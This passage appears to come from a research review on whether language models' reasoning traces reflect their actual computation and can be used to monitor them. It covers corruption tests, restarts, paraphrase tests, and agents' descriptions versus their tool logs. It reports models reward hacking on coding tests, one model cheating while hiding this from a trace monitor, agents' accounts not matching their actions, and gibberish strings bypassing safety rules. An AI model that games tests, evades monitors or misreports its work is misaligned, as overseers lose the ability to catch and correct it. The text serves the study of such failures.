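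Corruption tests can also make the line where a trace states the answer look like the place where the model works it out. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave Qwen2.5-3B worked solutions to school problems and corrupted the last third of each. Accuracy fell by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed the closing line, "The answer is X", the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. Several models with about 7 billion parameters almost always answered wrongly when a correct solution ended with a wrong answer, while Qwen2.5-32B followed the wrong answer about 1% of the time. The solutions came from the dataset, so the results show how a model reads a finished solution, which may differ from how it uses a trace it is still writing.

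The decisive sentence that Scalena and colleagues found may likewise be the first to state the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) tracks how each step changes the chance of reaching a given answer. In wrong responses, statements of a final answer affected the outcome more than any other type of step.

Some researchers combine the effects of many cuts into one score. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), a score of zero means that the answer depends on the question alone. A higher score is not always better. *CRoS* (2026) reports that models trained to raise such scores wrote less informative traces. A model that has to guess is likely to change its answer wherever someone cuts the trace, which raises the score. Rewarding models for changing their answers after an inserted mistake made them explore less and correct themselves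 less. A model that spots the mistake and repairs it keeps its original answer, so this test would count its trace as unused.

### Restarting partway through

*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) found that cutting a trace short sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one. In *Beyond the Last Answer*, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) also cut a trace, at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", but they let the model carry on thinking from each cut and collected the answers. In one case the original trace ended in 50, but the most frequent answer from the restarts was 96, which was correct.

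One study tested seven open-weight models on the 2024 and 2025 exams of a difficult mathematics competition. Taking the most frequent answer raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points on the 2024 exam and 10 on the 2025 exam, or about four and three of the 30 problems on each. Answers varied less on problems the model had solved, so widely varying answers are a useful warning that the model may be wrong.

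The comparison favours the restarts because it sets one answer against a vote among many. Each call to the model also had its own limit of 8,192 new tokens, so a restart could continue past the point where the original response had to stop, and some of the improvement may come from this extra space. Two of Hammoud and colleagues' results show a drop in accuracy, which requires at least one case where the original answer was right and the most frequent one wrong, although they say they saw none.

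In half of the tests, the model always chose its most probable next token. A restart should then reproduce the rest of the original trace exactly, yet the answers often varied. Small differences, perhaps in the formatting around the cut, were apparently enough to change the answer.

Restarting a model from a partial trace can show how consistently it reaches the same answer, but not whether the written steps produced that answer. A model that already knew the answer and ignored its trace would give the same answer every time. An early mistake in the partial trace could also lead every restart to the same wrong answer.

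### Traces that outsiders can't see

All of these tests require the raw trace. For a hint test, a researcher only needs to read the trace, but a summary isn't enough because it might leave out a hint that the trace mentions. A corruption test also requires putting altered text back into the model's thinking, and Scalena and colleagues needed the probabilities of the answer tokens as well.

According to Kambhampati and colleagues, companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cite proprietary reasons for withholding raw traces but still charge customers for the tokens. OpenAI's o1 sometimes returned a cleaned-up summary instead of the raw trace. Outside researchers therefore work mostly with open-weight models. For example, Chen and colleagues compared reasoning styles in 24,444 traces, all from such models.

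Readers who see only a model's answer can miss its acknowledgement of a hint. In Young's results, a keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. This gap makes hint tests on closed models hard to interpret. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested such models on medical questions with misleading hints. Claude acknowledged the hints in 51% of cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. If the researchers could read only the text meant for users, those figures are weak evidence of what the hidden traces contained.

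Publishing raw traces has possible drawbacks too. In an experiment by Kambhampati and colleagues, people who saw a trace or a summary became more likely to accept wrong answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, worry that publication would pressure companies to train traces to look safe, which could make the traces less informative. They don't recommend for or against publication, but they ask developers to publish measurements of how well traces reveal a model's behaviour.

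### Whether to read traces as reasoning

Kambhampati and colleagues argue against reading traces as thinking. They develop the idea from the maze study that a trace works like extra prompt text. For a task T, a useful addition A satisfies

P(solved | T + A) > P(solved | T)

A doesn't have to be readable to meet this condition, and strings that look like gibberish to people can make a model ignore its safety rules. A word like "aha" may only imitate how people write when working through problems. Besides the maze results, Kambhampati and colleagues cite their question-answering experiments, in which models trained on incorrect traces outperformed models trained on correct ones. The word-problem results in the previous section showed the opposite. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend checking the solution itself and consider it unwise to depend on traces for safety monitoring.

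Korbak and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, want developers to monitor traces for signs of misbehaviour. Their main argument is that a model computes each token in a fixed number of sequential steps, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. The text is usually readable because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do.

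On easier tasks, a model may not need written steps but often writes them anyway, and these can also expose misbehaviour. For example, models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. Korbak and colleagues accept that traces are incomplete, that harmless-looking text can accompany harmful hidden reasoning, and that some harmful acts require little reasoning. The best-known practical support for their case for monitoring traces comes from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), in which monitors that read frontier models' traces reliably caught the models cheating on coding tasks.

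A monitor can be useful without a complete account of the computation, as long as the written steps reliably predict what the model does. Kambhampati and colleagues doubt that the steps are this reliable, and suspect that any readable meaning in them is coincidental and inherited from the training data. The two positions make different predictions about tasks that a model can't do without writing. If Korbak and colleagues are right, the text written for those tasks should usually show the important influences on the answer.

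Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this by removing one fact at a time from a prompt. Suppose a model makes the right diagnosis in 50% of runs when the prompt includes the patient's age and in 40% when it doesn't. At least 10 of every 50 right diagnoses, or 20%, then depend on the age, so at least 20% of the traces behind right diagnoses should use it. In general, with success rates p₁ and p₀ with and without the fact, the minimum share is

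R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

On a thyroid diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's right answers, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never used either fact. These percentages cover only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without a trace.

These facts might have influenced the model's answer only after it had finished the written work. To check, Bürger and colleagues took traces written without the fact, found the point where the answer had settled, and inserted the fact into the prompt without changing the trace. This produced only 7% of the usual effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the other field. The fact therefore had most of its effect through the writing of the trace, even though the trace didn't mention it.

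This is strong evidence that a trace can be necessary to the answer and still omit an important influence, but weaker evidence against monitoring traces for elaborate plots. A patient's sex can slightly bias many steps, while a plan to sabotage a project might need a long series of steps of its own. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to reveal more in such cases, and note that monitoring was almost perfect in an earlier study of behaviour that probably needed such steps. Their own experiments covered only harmless tasks and models with up to 31 billion parameters.

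Paraphrasing the trace is another way to test which position is right. If a trace helps the model only because of its exact wording, a paraphrase might help less. Lanham and colleagues found that paraphrased traces worked about as well as the originals, which suggests that the meaning mattered. But their traces averaged four sentences and came from a 2023 model, so researchers would need to repeat the test on models trained with extensive reinforcement learning. The most direct test for safety would be to give a model a task that requires both written steps and several steps of misbehaviour, then check whether a monitor that reads the trace predicts the misbehaviour better than one that sees only the actions.

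How closely a trace matches a model's behaviour may depend on how developers train the model. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that had learned to cheat on coding tests while hiding this from a monitor, which caught 1.4% of the cheating. They then rewarded the model for traces that made its output easier to predict, without using the monitor's verdicts. Afterwards the monitor caught 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The monitor still missed most of the cheating, but the experiment shows that training can strengthen the link between a trace and behaviour as well as weaken it. A model that can control what its trace contains could also weaken the link.

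### What an agent says and what it does

An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task, leaves a log of its tool calls as well as a reasoning trace. Kambhampati and colleagues exempt tool calls from their argument because the tool that receives a call must be able to interpret it. If an agent writes that it ran the tests, a reader can check the log to see whether it did.

Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared what coding agents wrote with the actions in their logs, measuring precision (the share of described actions that the agent took) and recall (the share of its actions that it described). As a baseline, Oderinwale calculated precision after shuffling the descriptions, so that each was compared with the wrong log.

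| Model | Precision | Precision after shuffling | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.800 | 0.713 | 1.000 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.857 | 0.732 | 0.833 |
| Claude 3.7, thinking | 0.625 | 0.623 | 0.800 |
| Claude 4 | 0.500 | 0.536 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.857 | 0.775 | 0.875 |

GPT-4's perfect recall can mean little, because shuffled descriptions also scored high. Nearly all coding agents read files, edit them and run tests, so a description of one job fits many others. For Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, the agent's own descriptions matched its actions about as well as shuffled ones did. Both models wrote more than the others, and a long account that considers many possible actions will include some the agent never takes. The low precision may therefore reflect abandoned ideas as much as false reports. These models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

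Descriptions of an agent's plan predicted poorly whether it would succeed. Oderinwale matched each run with the most similar other run and predicted that it would have the same result. Matching runs by the structure of their actions scored 0.347, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while matching them by the described plan scored 0.155, no better than random matching.

For instructions about actions, the log is much better evidence than the trace. If a prompt tells an agent to run the tests before submitting its work, for example, Oderinwale's search tool, ProcGrep, can find every run in which the agent submitted without testing. The best language model given the same kind of search scored 0.278, but the comparison favors ProcGrep because its own matches served as the correct answers. A log search can still miss a violation if the agent runs the wrong tests, or runs the right ones and ignores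 the result. It also can't show why the agent skipped a step, so the researcher has to read the trace to investigate that.
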